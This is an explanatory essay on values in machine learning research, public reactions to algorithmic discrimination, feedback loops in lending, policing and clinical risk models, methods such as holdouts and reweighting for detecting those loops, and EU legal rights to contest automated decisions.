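Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the values that researchers appeal to when they justify their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented a property as desirable, more than 3,500 in total. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

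| What the paper contains | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Praise for performance | 96% |
| Praise for generalization (working on new data) | 89% |
| Praise for quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Praise for efficiency | 84% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| At least some justification of its link to that need | 15% |
| Any mention of possible negative effects | 2% |
| Any mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

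Only one of the two papers that mentioned negative effects discussed them. The researchers also found that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19.

Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgement. When two annotators worked on the same paper, they agreed 87 per cent of the time. After correcting for chance, their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was better on whether papers discussed social needs and harms. An earlier version of the study, in Birhane's doctoral thesis, lists 67 values where the later one has 59, so the exact list shouldn't carry much weight. But such disagreements are far too small to explain the gap between 84 per cent for efficiency and 2 per cent for harm.

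It is less clear what these counts mean. A paper proving that a training method converges may have no particular social harm to discuss, and authors with limited space may leave out things they care about. The sample consists of papers chosen for their influence and ends in 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors for broader impact statements. The counts are best read as a record of what authors thought would persuade reviewers. Later researchers have tried to automate the analysis. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers more of computer science but uses only abstracts, and authors are more likely to raise harms in a discussion section. Birhane and colleagues had also found that keyword searches and simple classifiers missed values that authors expressed indirectly.

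The team concedes that hardly anyone argues in print that machine learning is neutral. Milder claims also shield the field from criticism: that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects lie outside the field's expertise, or that the fault lies with whoever deployed the system on bad data. Any of these may be true of a given system. But if researchers accept all three, critics have nobody in the field to complain to.

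### Reactions to the same discrimination by a person and by an algorithm

Psychologists have tested whether people judge discrimination more leniently when software does it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because women's applications got low ratings at the first stage. Some read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. Both groups answered on scales from 0 to 100.

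| What participants rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| How objective the rater was | 51.0 | 25.5 |
| How far the rater discriminated | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Their outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Their outrage at the company before they learned of any discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Their outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

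These figures come from four separate experiments. Participants recognised the algorithm's discrimination but were less angry about it, mainly because they saw less prejudice behind it. The effect is probably real but modest. The first 240 people in the outrage experiment showed no significant difference, and one appeared only when the sample grew to about 800. In a British sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the population, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, though smaller follow-ups found larger effects.

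The company itself gained less. Participants disliked its use of an algorithm from the start, so their anger rose less when they learned of the discrimination, but it ended up at about the same level as when a person had discriminated. In another experiment, people who compared two companies directly judged the one with the discriminating algorithm slightly less harshly. They also gave a company less credit for treating women well if an algorithm was responsible.

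Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI showed the largest difference in outrage between discrimination by an algorithm and discrimination by a person. Outrage at the algorithm also depended on its developer's reputation. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 5.83 when the firm was known for treating women badly, almost the same as for a human discriminator, and 4.96 when the firm was known for treating them well, although the algorithm had done the same thing.

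The lower liability rating may be reasonable, because participants had to judge intentional discrimination and an algorithm has no intentions of its own. Bigman and colleagues don't call the weaker outrage irrational, since algorithms may discriminate less than people do. But they worry that weaker outrage may let discrimination continue unopposed, because outrage leads people to organise against it.

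Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, also found that people were less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased when an algorithm produced it. They attribute this instead to a belief that algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone, which leads people to conclude that the results must be fair. The effect held among members of stigmatized groups as well as the general public, and it made people less willing to act against a potentially discriminatory result. Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, report seven studies on the same tendency to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans.

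Bonezzi and Ostinelli also report that people become more willing to accept stereotypes. Someone who trusts the process and sees it rank women lower may naturally conclude that women are less able. Bigman and colleagues' results don't support this effect. After reading about the discrimination, their participants were asked whether men are statistically better at mathematics, and average agreement was 19.8 when an algorithm had discriminated and 19.7 when a person had. But this was a single question, and people may be reluctant to agree with it openly.

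*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) examines the people who lose out. It describes earlier evidence as conflicting and reports one study of existing data and four experiments on racial minorities, women and older adults. These groups reacted more strongly when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a prejudiced person might. Discrimination from unrepresentative training data, or from a proxy such as a postcode, had this effect, but discrimination from a statistical rule did not. The paper also cites a 2018 survey of 4,594 American adults, in which 45 per cent of Black respondents and 25 per cent of white respondents considered financial algorithms unfair. Algorithms' reputation for objectivity is thus weaker among people with more reason to expect bad treatment.

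### When trust prevails and when it breaks down

Other experiments test whether people follow an algorithm's advice. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice and let them revise their answer. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

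Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The weight is how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 74 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found what looks like the opposite. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than participants who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

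The findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail first. People often trust an algorithm with a numerical estimate until they see it make a mistake. They are warier of using one for decisions that seem to need human understanding. Before Bigman and colleagues mentioned any discrimination, participants rated the acceptability of résumé screening at 73.4 out of 100 when a person did it and 57.4 when an algorithm did. But where impartiality is the main concern, as in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, a majority may prefer the algorithm.

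Visible errors are therefore an important check on trust, but feedback loops can hide them. A lender's staff never see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they may keep trusting the model for years without seeing the kind of mistakes that put off Dietvorst's participants.

### How a loop supplies its own evidence

A loop can also produce records that seem to confirm the model's predictions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interview badly. An algorithm trained on the firm's employees will then underestimate women.

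Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply to a firm interview well and would sell $120,000 of goods a month, while the rest interview badly and would sell $80,000. The manager hires equal numbers of both kinds of men but only women who interview badly, and nobody records the interviews. In the firm's files, men sell $100,000 on average and women $80,000. A model trained on those files predicts these averages, and a test on employees left out of the training data confirms them. The firm therefore hires fewer women. The same manager selects the few it still hires, so their sales match the forecast again.

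These matches do not support the model, as the rule for updating odds makes clear:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the model is right about women) / P(evidence if it is wrong).

The files would show average sales of $80,000 whether women really sold less or the manager had turned away the best women. The two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many years of records the firm collects. The loan model's accurate forecasts are no better as evidence.

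Some feedback loops make a model look less accurate than it is. The hospital readmission model's forecasts looked wrong because acting on them prevented readmissions. Whether a loop makes a model look better or worse, we can learn little from comparing its forecasts with outcomes unless we also consider what the records would have looked like if the model were mistaken.

### Who has to prove what

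Efficiency gives an institution a second advantage over its critics, because it can usually measure savings sooner and more cheaply than anyone can measure harm. Suppose an agency automates its decisions on 50,000 benefit claims a year and saves $2 million. The saving appears in the next accounts. A critic suspects that wrongful refusals have risen from 1 to 2 per cent of claims, which would mean 500 more people a year. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the critic needs about

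(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.01 · 0.99 + 0.02 · 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

claims decided before the change and as many decided after it. Someone has to work out the correct decision in each of these 4,600 cases, and the agency holds the files.

If the agency treats the saving as proven and the harm as speculation, the system stays. But the difference in evidence may reflect only how much each side could afford to measure. If a rule required the agency to review the files before switching to the system, the side that has the records and makes the saving would pay for the review. American discrimination law does something similar. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, once a plaintiff shows that a hiring rule disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, the employer has to justify the rule.

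For an individual the burden can be much heavier. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested at home in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of internet photographs. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The software's manufacturer said that police must corroborate a match independently, and Vagle writes that an investigation before the arrest would readily have turned up the facts that cleared her. The police had treated a possible match as close to proof, though no feedback loop was involved. Legal presumptions that computers work properly can make such results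 even harder to dispute.

### The case for algorithms as discrimination detectors

Kleinberg and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that algorithms can have a "veneer of unimpeachable objectivity" and that calling a decision data-driven doesn't make it unbiased. But they argue that critics often overlook how hard it is to prove discrimination by people. A manager accused of bias may lie or not know why one candidate seemed better. One study found that recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé. If a firm has made ten hires in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, no statistical test can show whether it passed over an equally qualified woman.

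An algorithm makes some of these questions answerable. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past data. People setting up the trainer must choose which outcome to predict, which inputs to offer, and which data and procedure to use. A police department that wants "good officers", for example, has to decide whether that means officers who make many arrests or those who get on well with residents. These choices fully determine the screener, so an investigator can trace any bias the algorithm adds back to one of them. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and run the screener again, which no court can do with a manager's past decision.

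This requires access to specific records:

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The outcome chosen for prediction | Check whether another available outcome would have produced a smaller disparity |
| The inputs offered to the model | Compare them with the information that similar firms collect |
| The training data and procedure | Compare the people in the data with all applicants, and retrain to see whether a much more accurate model was possible |
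| A working copy of the screener | Change one characteristic at a time and see whether the decision changes |
| A log of human overrides | Separate the model's decisions from those of staff |

An investigator can test a screener without understanding its inner workings, so a model's complexity is no excuse for refusing a test. Firms can still prevent one in other ways. Vendors often treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and public agencies may lack the expertise to demand more in a contract. Search engines and advertising platforms can retrain their models so quickly that they keep no copy of the one that made a particular decision. A law could require them to store a copy, and Kleinberg and colleagues compare the expense with that of the record-keeping American regulators imposed on financial trading after the 2008 crash. They concede that without safeguards, discrimination could become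 even harder to detect than it is now. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) again argue that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination, but also require a level of specificity that human decisions seldom have.

That specificity also makes value choices visible. The researchers used data on 4,274 white and 469 Black American students to simulate college admissions under two models. Under both, 14 per cent of those admitted would go on to get low grades. The model that ignored race admitted a class that was 7 per cent Black, while the one that used race admitted a class that was 19 per cent Black, because high school results predicted college grades differently in the two groups. A college couldn't simply adopt the second model today, since the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, and not everyone would want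 it to. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that liberals and racial minorities rated algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The two sides disagreed about who, if anyone, is disadvantaged, and a more accurate model would not settle that disagreement.

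Better prediction can help the people whom a system harms most. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that New York could jail 42 per cent fewer defendants before trial, with no rise in missed court dates, if it followed an algorithm's predictions instead of its judges'. Most of those released would be Black or Hispanic. The city could instead use the predictions to jail as many people as before and have fewer missed hearings, so it would still have to choose between the two goals.

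Their argument is convincing for a fixed model with complete records, if someone has the right to inspect them. Feedback loops are harder to investigate. Investigators at the firm with the threatened manager could see that few women were hired, and a comparison with all the women who applied might make them suspicious. But the screener would pass every test of whether it had learned its data correctly, and no file would show how much the women the manager turned away would have sold. To find out, the firm would have to hire some women like them.

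## Detecting a feedback loop and correcting for it

Most reliable ways of finding a feedback loop involve an experiment, such as hiring some of the women whom the threatened manager would have turned away. The usual check on a deployed system is an audit, in which an examiner compares the model's predictions with recorded outcomes, overall and for different groups. Audits can uncover many problems, including the wrong target in the hospital software, but they are poorly suited to finding loops.

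### What a single audit leaves out

In the loan example, the model's forecast rose from 10 to 20 per cent because its own prices caused extra defaults. An auditor who arrives after the forecast has settled finds that it matches the default rate of 20 per cent, and can't see the earlier rise in one year's figures. Those figures cover only the borrowers the bank approved, at the prices it set, so they don't show how the same people would have done at the base rate. Yearly audits would reveal the rise, but a recession could explain it just as well.

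Anyone with the data can measure a disparity in an adaptive algorithm's results on a given day, though the measurement may soon be out of date. Matias and Wright (2022) therefore go too far in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* when they argue that nobody can test such an algorithm for bias because it reflects people's behaviour instead of judging it independently. A remedy may also soon be out of date. In 2012 Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. Auditors might well have judged the restriction a success on the day it was introduced, but the people promoting the material adapted and became more popular.

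Continuous monitoring does not rely on a single date, but someone still has to decide what to measure and on whom. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring procedures, each pairing one of three criteria with one of two sources of data. In simulations, some procedures worked better than others.

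### Drift from the model and drift from outside

Engineers already use software that alerts them when incoming data change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two common detectors on simulated data with self-reinforcing loops. One tracks the model's error rate, and it never detected the loops because they made the model more accurate. The other tracks the data themselves. When paired with a model that caused the loops, it detected all but the weakest, but it would have reacted the same way to a change the model didn't cause.

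To separate the two causes, the researchers override the model. For example, a lender could divide applicants into two income bands. For the next 1,000 applications, it would treat everyone in the first band as a good risk and everyone in the second as a bad one, whatever the model predicts, and then swap the bands. If approvals encourage similar people to apply, applications from a band should increase while the lender favours it and stop increasing after the swap. A recession could also affect applications, but its effect would not follow the lender's swaps.

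In simulations, this method detected strong loops almost every time but rarely detected the weakest ones. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs that contained no loop, a rate the researchers consider low even though they had set the significance level at 1 per cent. The method failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 per cent of transactions were fraudulent. It also has to run early, because there is no drift to detect once a model has driven the data to a stable state. No real dataset with a known loop was available for testing. A lender using the method would have to misjudge some applicants on purpose.

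### A holdout for the loan model

A holdout is a simpler method, in which the bank picks 5 per cent of its approved borrowers at random and charges them the base rate, whatever the model predicts. A recession affects these borrowers and the rest alike, so a lasting difference between the two groups' default rates comes from the interest rate they are charged.

Let p₀ be the default rate in the holdout and p₁ the rate among the other borrowers, who outnumber the holdout 19 to 1. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the holdout needs about

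n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)/19] / (p₁ − p₀)²

borrowers.

| Default rate in the holdout | Default rate among the others | Held-out borrowers needed | Borrowers needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 77 | 1,540 |
| 10% | 15% | 303 | 6,070 |
| 10% | 11% | 7,460 | 149,000 |

These figures are approximate. A stricter version of the formula gives about 112 held-out borrowers in the first row, but the contrast between the rows hardly changes. A bank that makes 10,000 loans a year would have enough borrowers to detect the large effect in two months and the small one in 15 years, plus the time the loans take to mature. Over those 15 years, the one-point effect would cause about 1,400 extra defaults. Small, persistent loops are therefore the hardest to detect, even though their harm adds up.

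Holding out half of all borrowers would reduce the total needed for the last row to about 29,500, or three years of lending. But the bank would then give up its risk premium on half its loans, so it has a reason to keep the holdout small.

The comparison also assumes that the model affects held-out borrowers in no other way. If other lenders see the risk scores and cut these borrowers' credit, the holdout will understate the model's effect.

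### When retraining settles in the wrong place

A holdout can also supply data for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of illness is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. Doctors treat more intensively when the risk score is higher. Retraining can settle at a score of 30 per cent, because doctors respond to that score with half-strength treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30 per cent.

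To follow the steps, assume that doctors give full treatment at a score of 60 per cent and proportionally less below that. With a score of θ, the patient's actual risk is then

0.50 − 0.40 · θ/0.60.

The first model correctly predicts an untreated risk of 50 per cent, and the treatment that follows lowers the actual risk to 17 per cent. The retrained model therefore predicts 17 per cent, doctors treat less intensively, and the risk rises to 39 per cent. With further retraining, the risk moves to 24 per cent, then 34, and eventually converges on 30. The final model is perfectly calibrated, like the settled loan model, but the patient's risk would have stayed at 17 per cent if the hospital had never retrained.

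Fybish and Susnjak note in their review that repeated retraining can converge to different stable points depending on where it starts, and can even converge to one that maximizes performative risk. So convergence is not evidence that a model's performative risk is low.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that the hospital hide the score from doctors for a random group of patients and fit each new model to that group alone. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace this group, because doctors may have left them untreated for reasons they didn't record.

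The researchers calculated the size of such a holdout group for a pre-eclampsia risk score. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, the best holdout was 10,271 of about 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6 per cent. A second method suggested 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side, since a model trained on too few patients can do more harm than a slightly oversized holdout. They calculated these sizes for retraining the model, so a hospital that wanted to detect a small feedback loop might need a different number.

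They also prove that, if risks keep changing and more accurate scores prevent more illness, the harm from inaccurate scores grows at least in proportion to the population under any strategy that never fully recovers the risk people would face without treatment. With a well-chosen holdout and update schedule, the harm grows only as the population to the power 2/3. A population ten times as large would then suffer about 4.6 times the harm, instead of at least ten times.

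### The objection to leaving people out

Held-out patients go without a risk score that could help them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that this conflicts with a doctor's duty to do the best for each patient, and that a hospital selecting patients at random would not ask for their consent. But they argue that doctors can still use their own judgement to give held-out patients any treatment, and that without a holdout, the retrained score will underestimate risk for the people who most need treatment and be less accurate for all future patients. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be inaccurate for everyone else.

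The argument about future patients holds only if there is no other way to recover the untreated risk. A hospital that recorded exactly which treatments followed from each score might be able to recover it with statistical methods, but Chislett and colleagues say that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems for this. A harder problem is that a more useful score distorts the data more, so the need for a holdout increases along with the harm to each held-out patient of going without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that where it is unacceptable for even one patient to lack a score, the hospital must accept a less accurate one. They find holdouts easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often good enough.

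Police could create a holdout by randomly choosing areas or people for officers to deal with without consulting the forecast. If forecasts prevent crime, residents of the held-out areas may suffer more of it, and the police can't ask each resident for consent. However, patrols can continue during a holdout. In the Los Angeles trial, a human analyst chose the patrol locations on some days, and officers could keep answering calls as usual.

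People may also benefit from being left out of a forecast. Matias and Wright describe Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, a Chicago man with no criminal record, whose name entered a predictive policing system after he was injured in a drive-by shooting. Immigration agents detained him at home in 2017. When nobody knows whether a forecast protects or burdens people, it is easier to justify choosing at random who is subject to it than applying it to everyone. The held-out areas would also need their own crime records and forecasts to reveal a feedback loop, but in Los Angeles the analyst and the algorithm shared one set of records.

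### Introducing a system in stages

An institution that plans to use a model everywhere can introduce it in stages, choosing at random which places get it first. Say a bank starts using its pricing model in 20 of its 40 branches and waits two years before extending it to the rest. In that time, the default rate rises from 10 to 18 per cent in the first 20 branches and from 10 to 13 per cent in the others. Defaults rose by 3 percentage points without the model and 8 with it, so the best estimate of the model's effect is the difference of 5 points.

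This is a holdout made of whole branches, and it needs more people than one made of individuals. Borrowers at the same branch share a local economy, so their outcomes tend to be alike and each additional borrower adds less information. With m borrowers per branch and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 100 borrowers and a correlation of 0.02, that is almost 3. The comparison also ends when the last branch adopts the model, so it can miss a loop that takes longer to develop than the rollout lasts.

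Hospitals could also withhold the score for some patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors who have learned how a score behaves may apply what they learned to these patients too, and that assigning them separate staff would prevent this. Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding the score across whole areas makes patients' care depend on where they live, and that a few hospitals may not represent the country.

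### Exploring and reweighting

A holdout of approved borrowers provides no information about the applicants the bank refuses. To learn about them, the bank has to explore, which means deliberately approving some applicants against the model's recommendation.

The lender that requires an 80 per cent repayment rate shut out a group after only 14 of its 20 trial borrowers repaid, although the group's true rate was 85 per cent. If 1,000 members of the group apply each year and the lender approves 5 per cent of them at random, it makes 50 loans a year. After two years, including the trial, it will have seen about 99 repayments from 120 loans, or 82.5 per cent, and will usually start lending to the group again.

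Exploration does the most harm where the model is right that applicants are likely to default. If only half of a group would repay, half of the exploratory loans to that group end in default, which loses the bank money and damages the borrowers' credit. The bank can limit this harm by making exploratory loans only to applicants just below its cut-off, but it then learns nothing about applicants with lower scores.

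Random approvals also allow the bank to correct its records by reweighting. If an applicant had a one in ten chance of approval, the bank counts that person's outcome ten times, to stand in for the nine similar applicants it refused. With N applicants, the estimated default rate is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over approved applicants, πᵢ is the applicant's chance of approval, and yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The filter that discards police discoveries in proportion to patrols relies on the same principle.

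Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants. Half have a 5 per cent risk of default and a 90 per cent chance of approval, and the other half have a 30 per cent risk and a 10 per cent chance of approval. On average, the bank approves 450 of the first group, of whom 22.5 default, and 50 of the second, of whom 15 default. The default rate among approved applicants is therefore 7.5 per cent. Reweighting divides each group's defaults by its chance of approval, which gives 22.5/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 175 defaults among 1,000 applicants, or 17.5 per cent, the true rate for all applicants.

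Reweighting fails if the bank never approves anyone below a fixed cut-off, because that group has no outcomes to weight. If the chance of approval is tiny, a handful of borrowers determines the result. The bank must also know each applicant's chance of approval accurately. If a loan officer approves the weak applicants who seem most reliable and doesn't record why, the whole group will look safer than it is. Reweighting also corrects only for which outcomes the bank sees, so it still counts defaults caused by high loan prices.

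### Forecasts for each possible action

A conditional forecast accounts for changed outcomes directly by predicting the outcome separately for each action. For the settled loan model, it would give a 10 per cent chance of default at the base rate and 20 per cent at the current price. Conditional forecasts also help to separate the causes of drift. If defaults at the base rate later rise to 13 per cent, something outside the pricing model has changed. If total defaults rise while the default rate at each price holds steady, it is probably because the bank is charging more people the higher price.

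Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters took a simpler approach and predicted only over periods too short for new policies to have much effect. A bank can't do this if its loans last for years.

A conditional forecast predicts what would happen at each price a bank might charge, but the bank can check only the prediction for the price it did charge. A holdout would supply observations at other prices, so the two methods are more useful together.

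### Simulating years of decisions

Of these methods, only simulation can be used before a system starts affecting people. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation tool that developers can use at the design stage. The developer provides a dataset of the people affected, a measure of unfairness, design options and assumptions about how people respond to decisions. For loans, one assumption is how many points a default takes off a credit score. The tool simulates many rounds of decisions for each combination of options and assumptions, and repeats each simulation until the average result is stable. A regression then estimates how much each choice contributes to unfairness over time.

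The researchers tried it on three cases:

| Case | Measure of unfairness | Change during the simulation | Most influential factor | Share of variation it explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | Up 3.2 percentage points on average | The lending rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | Gap in average score between men and women | From 0.25% to 2.86% | The type of model | 97% |
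| Predictive policing | Differences between districts in policing | From 0.7% to 21.5% | How much crime comes to light outside hot spots | 69% |

For loans, the rule that maximised the bank's returns led to less unfairness over time than one designed to treat the two groups equally at each step. For policing, the result suggests that a city should find out how many crimes are discovered away from the predicted hot spots before it works on finer details. The tool can also save computing time by testing only some combinations. In the loan case, testing 33 of the 768 combinations produced a similar ranking of the main factors and took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

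Yining She and colleagues did not compare the simulations with real outcomes, which would have required deploying unfair systems and recording the damage. They point out that their results agree with earlier work, including the police urn model and Liu and colleagues' study of lending. But that work also relies on models, and the simulations borrow some of its assumptions, so the agreement is weak evidence about actual banks and police forces. A simulation also can't reveal a loop that its developer left out of the assumptions. It is most useful for deciding what to measure after deployment.

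### Matching the response to the loop

Few institutions will do all of this for every model. Fybish and Susnjak propose choosing a response by rating a system's performativity as low, medium or high in two respects. Strength is how much deployment changes the data. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are, which is different from how important the prediction is. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives, but its performative impact is negligible because it doesn't move the hurricane. They give an example for each combination:

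| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Forecasts of demand in shops | A one-off exploit that changes a market |
| Medium | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Risk scores for bail |
| High | Characters in a computer game | Surge pricing for rides | Credit scoring |

If strength is low and impact is low or medium, the review recommends ordinary monitoring for outside changes. If impact is low but strength is medium or high, it considers automatic retraining or optimisation acceptable. If impact is high, it recommends that people take charge and redesign the system around the outcome they want, rather than rely on automatic retraining. These three categories leave out systems with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as surge pricing, although the review suggests an algorithmic method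 for each example.

Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and one of their examples shows how easily they go wrong. They rate demand forecasts as medium impact because bad forecasts cost shops money, but those losses come from inaccuracy, not performativity. Strength is even harder to rate because it requires the kind of evidence that a holdout provides. A bank whose prices raise defaults from 10 to 11 per cent could easily rate its model's strength as low. If it also rated the impact as medium, it would keep retraining the model automatically and look for the cause of any drift outside the bank.

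## Challenging an automated decision by complaint or in court

A borrower cannot test a bank's loan model with a holdout, as the bank can. Someone who believes an automated decision was wrong starts with a refusal letter and whatever information the law lets them demand. Their practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed is called contestability. To obtain a remedy, they must learn that an institution used a system, find out how it worked and what data it relied on, show an error, link that error to the harm, and persuade someone with authority to put things right. If only half of the people who reached each of these five steps got past it, about 3 in 100 of those wronged would obtain a remedy.

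### What an appeal leaves unchanged

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because their credit file contains a stranger's debt. The applicant complains, the bank removes the debt, and the new score clears the cut-off. The applicant gets the loan, but the model is unchanged and will refuse the next person with the same kind of mistake in their file.

Appeals also add little to the training data. Suppose that in one year the bank refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid. Fifty complain and 20 win. The bank can train its next model on those 20 repayments, but it still has no repayment data for the other 980 people. It can't treat the 20 as representative of the rest, because people who complain and win probably had clearer errors in their files, or more time and better advice. Even the 20 add nothing if the bank records them as manual exceptions and leaves them out of training.

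The borrowers whom the settled loan model overcharges have an even harder case to make. Their files contain no mistake, and a complaints officer who checks one decision against the formula will find that it matches. Their complaint is that the price itself causes defaults, which nobody can see in a single file. To break the loop, someone has to challenge the pricing policy with evidence about many borrowers.

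### Explanations under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still put their case, contest the result and insist that a human review the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.

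The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities have advised that a token check does not count as human involvement. But participants in the hiring experiment copied a moderately biased AI almost exactly, and a reviewer with real authority may do the same.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA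 had produced it. The court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have had nobody to ask. The ruling reduces the problem of many hands, at least where one score largely settles the outcome.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a bank could say that an applicant scored 0.78 and would have scored 0.81 with €2,000 less debt.

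The judges also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

An explanation of this kind helps people find mistakes in their own records, but it is less useful against selective labels. The lender that shut out a group after 14 of 20 trial borrowers repaid could truthfully explain that 70 per cent of similar borrowers had repaid. That explanation would be clear and complete, but the applicant would have no way of knowing that the group's true repayment rate was 85 per cent.

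### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly addresses feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take suitable measures against any such loops.

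This wording doesn't clearly cover a loan model that a bank refits once a year and releases as a new version, because the model doesn't learn between releases. Article 10 partly covers this case by requiring developers to examine their training data for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. Neither article entitles a refused applicant to a new decision. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises the market, but the authority decides whether to act.

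Article 86 of the EU AI Act is more useful to an individual. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision.

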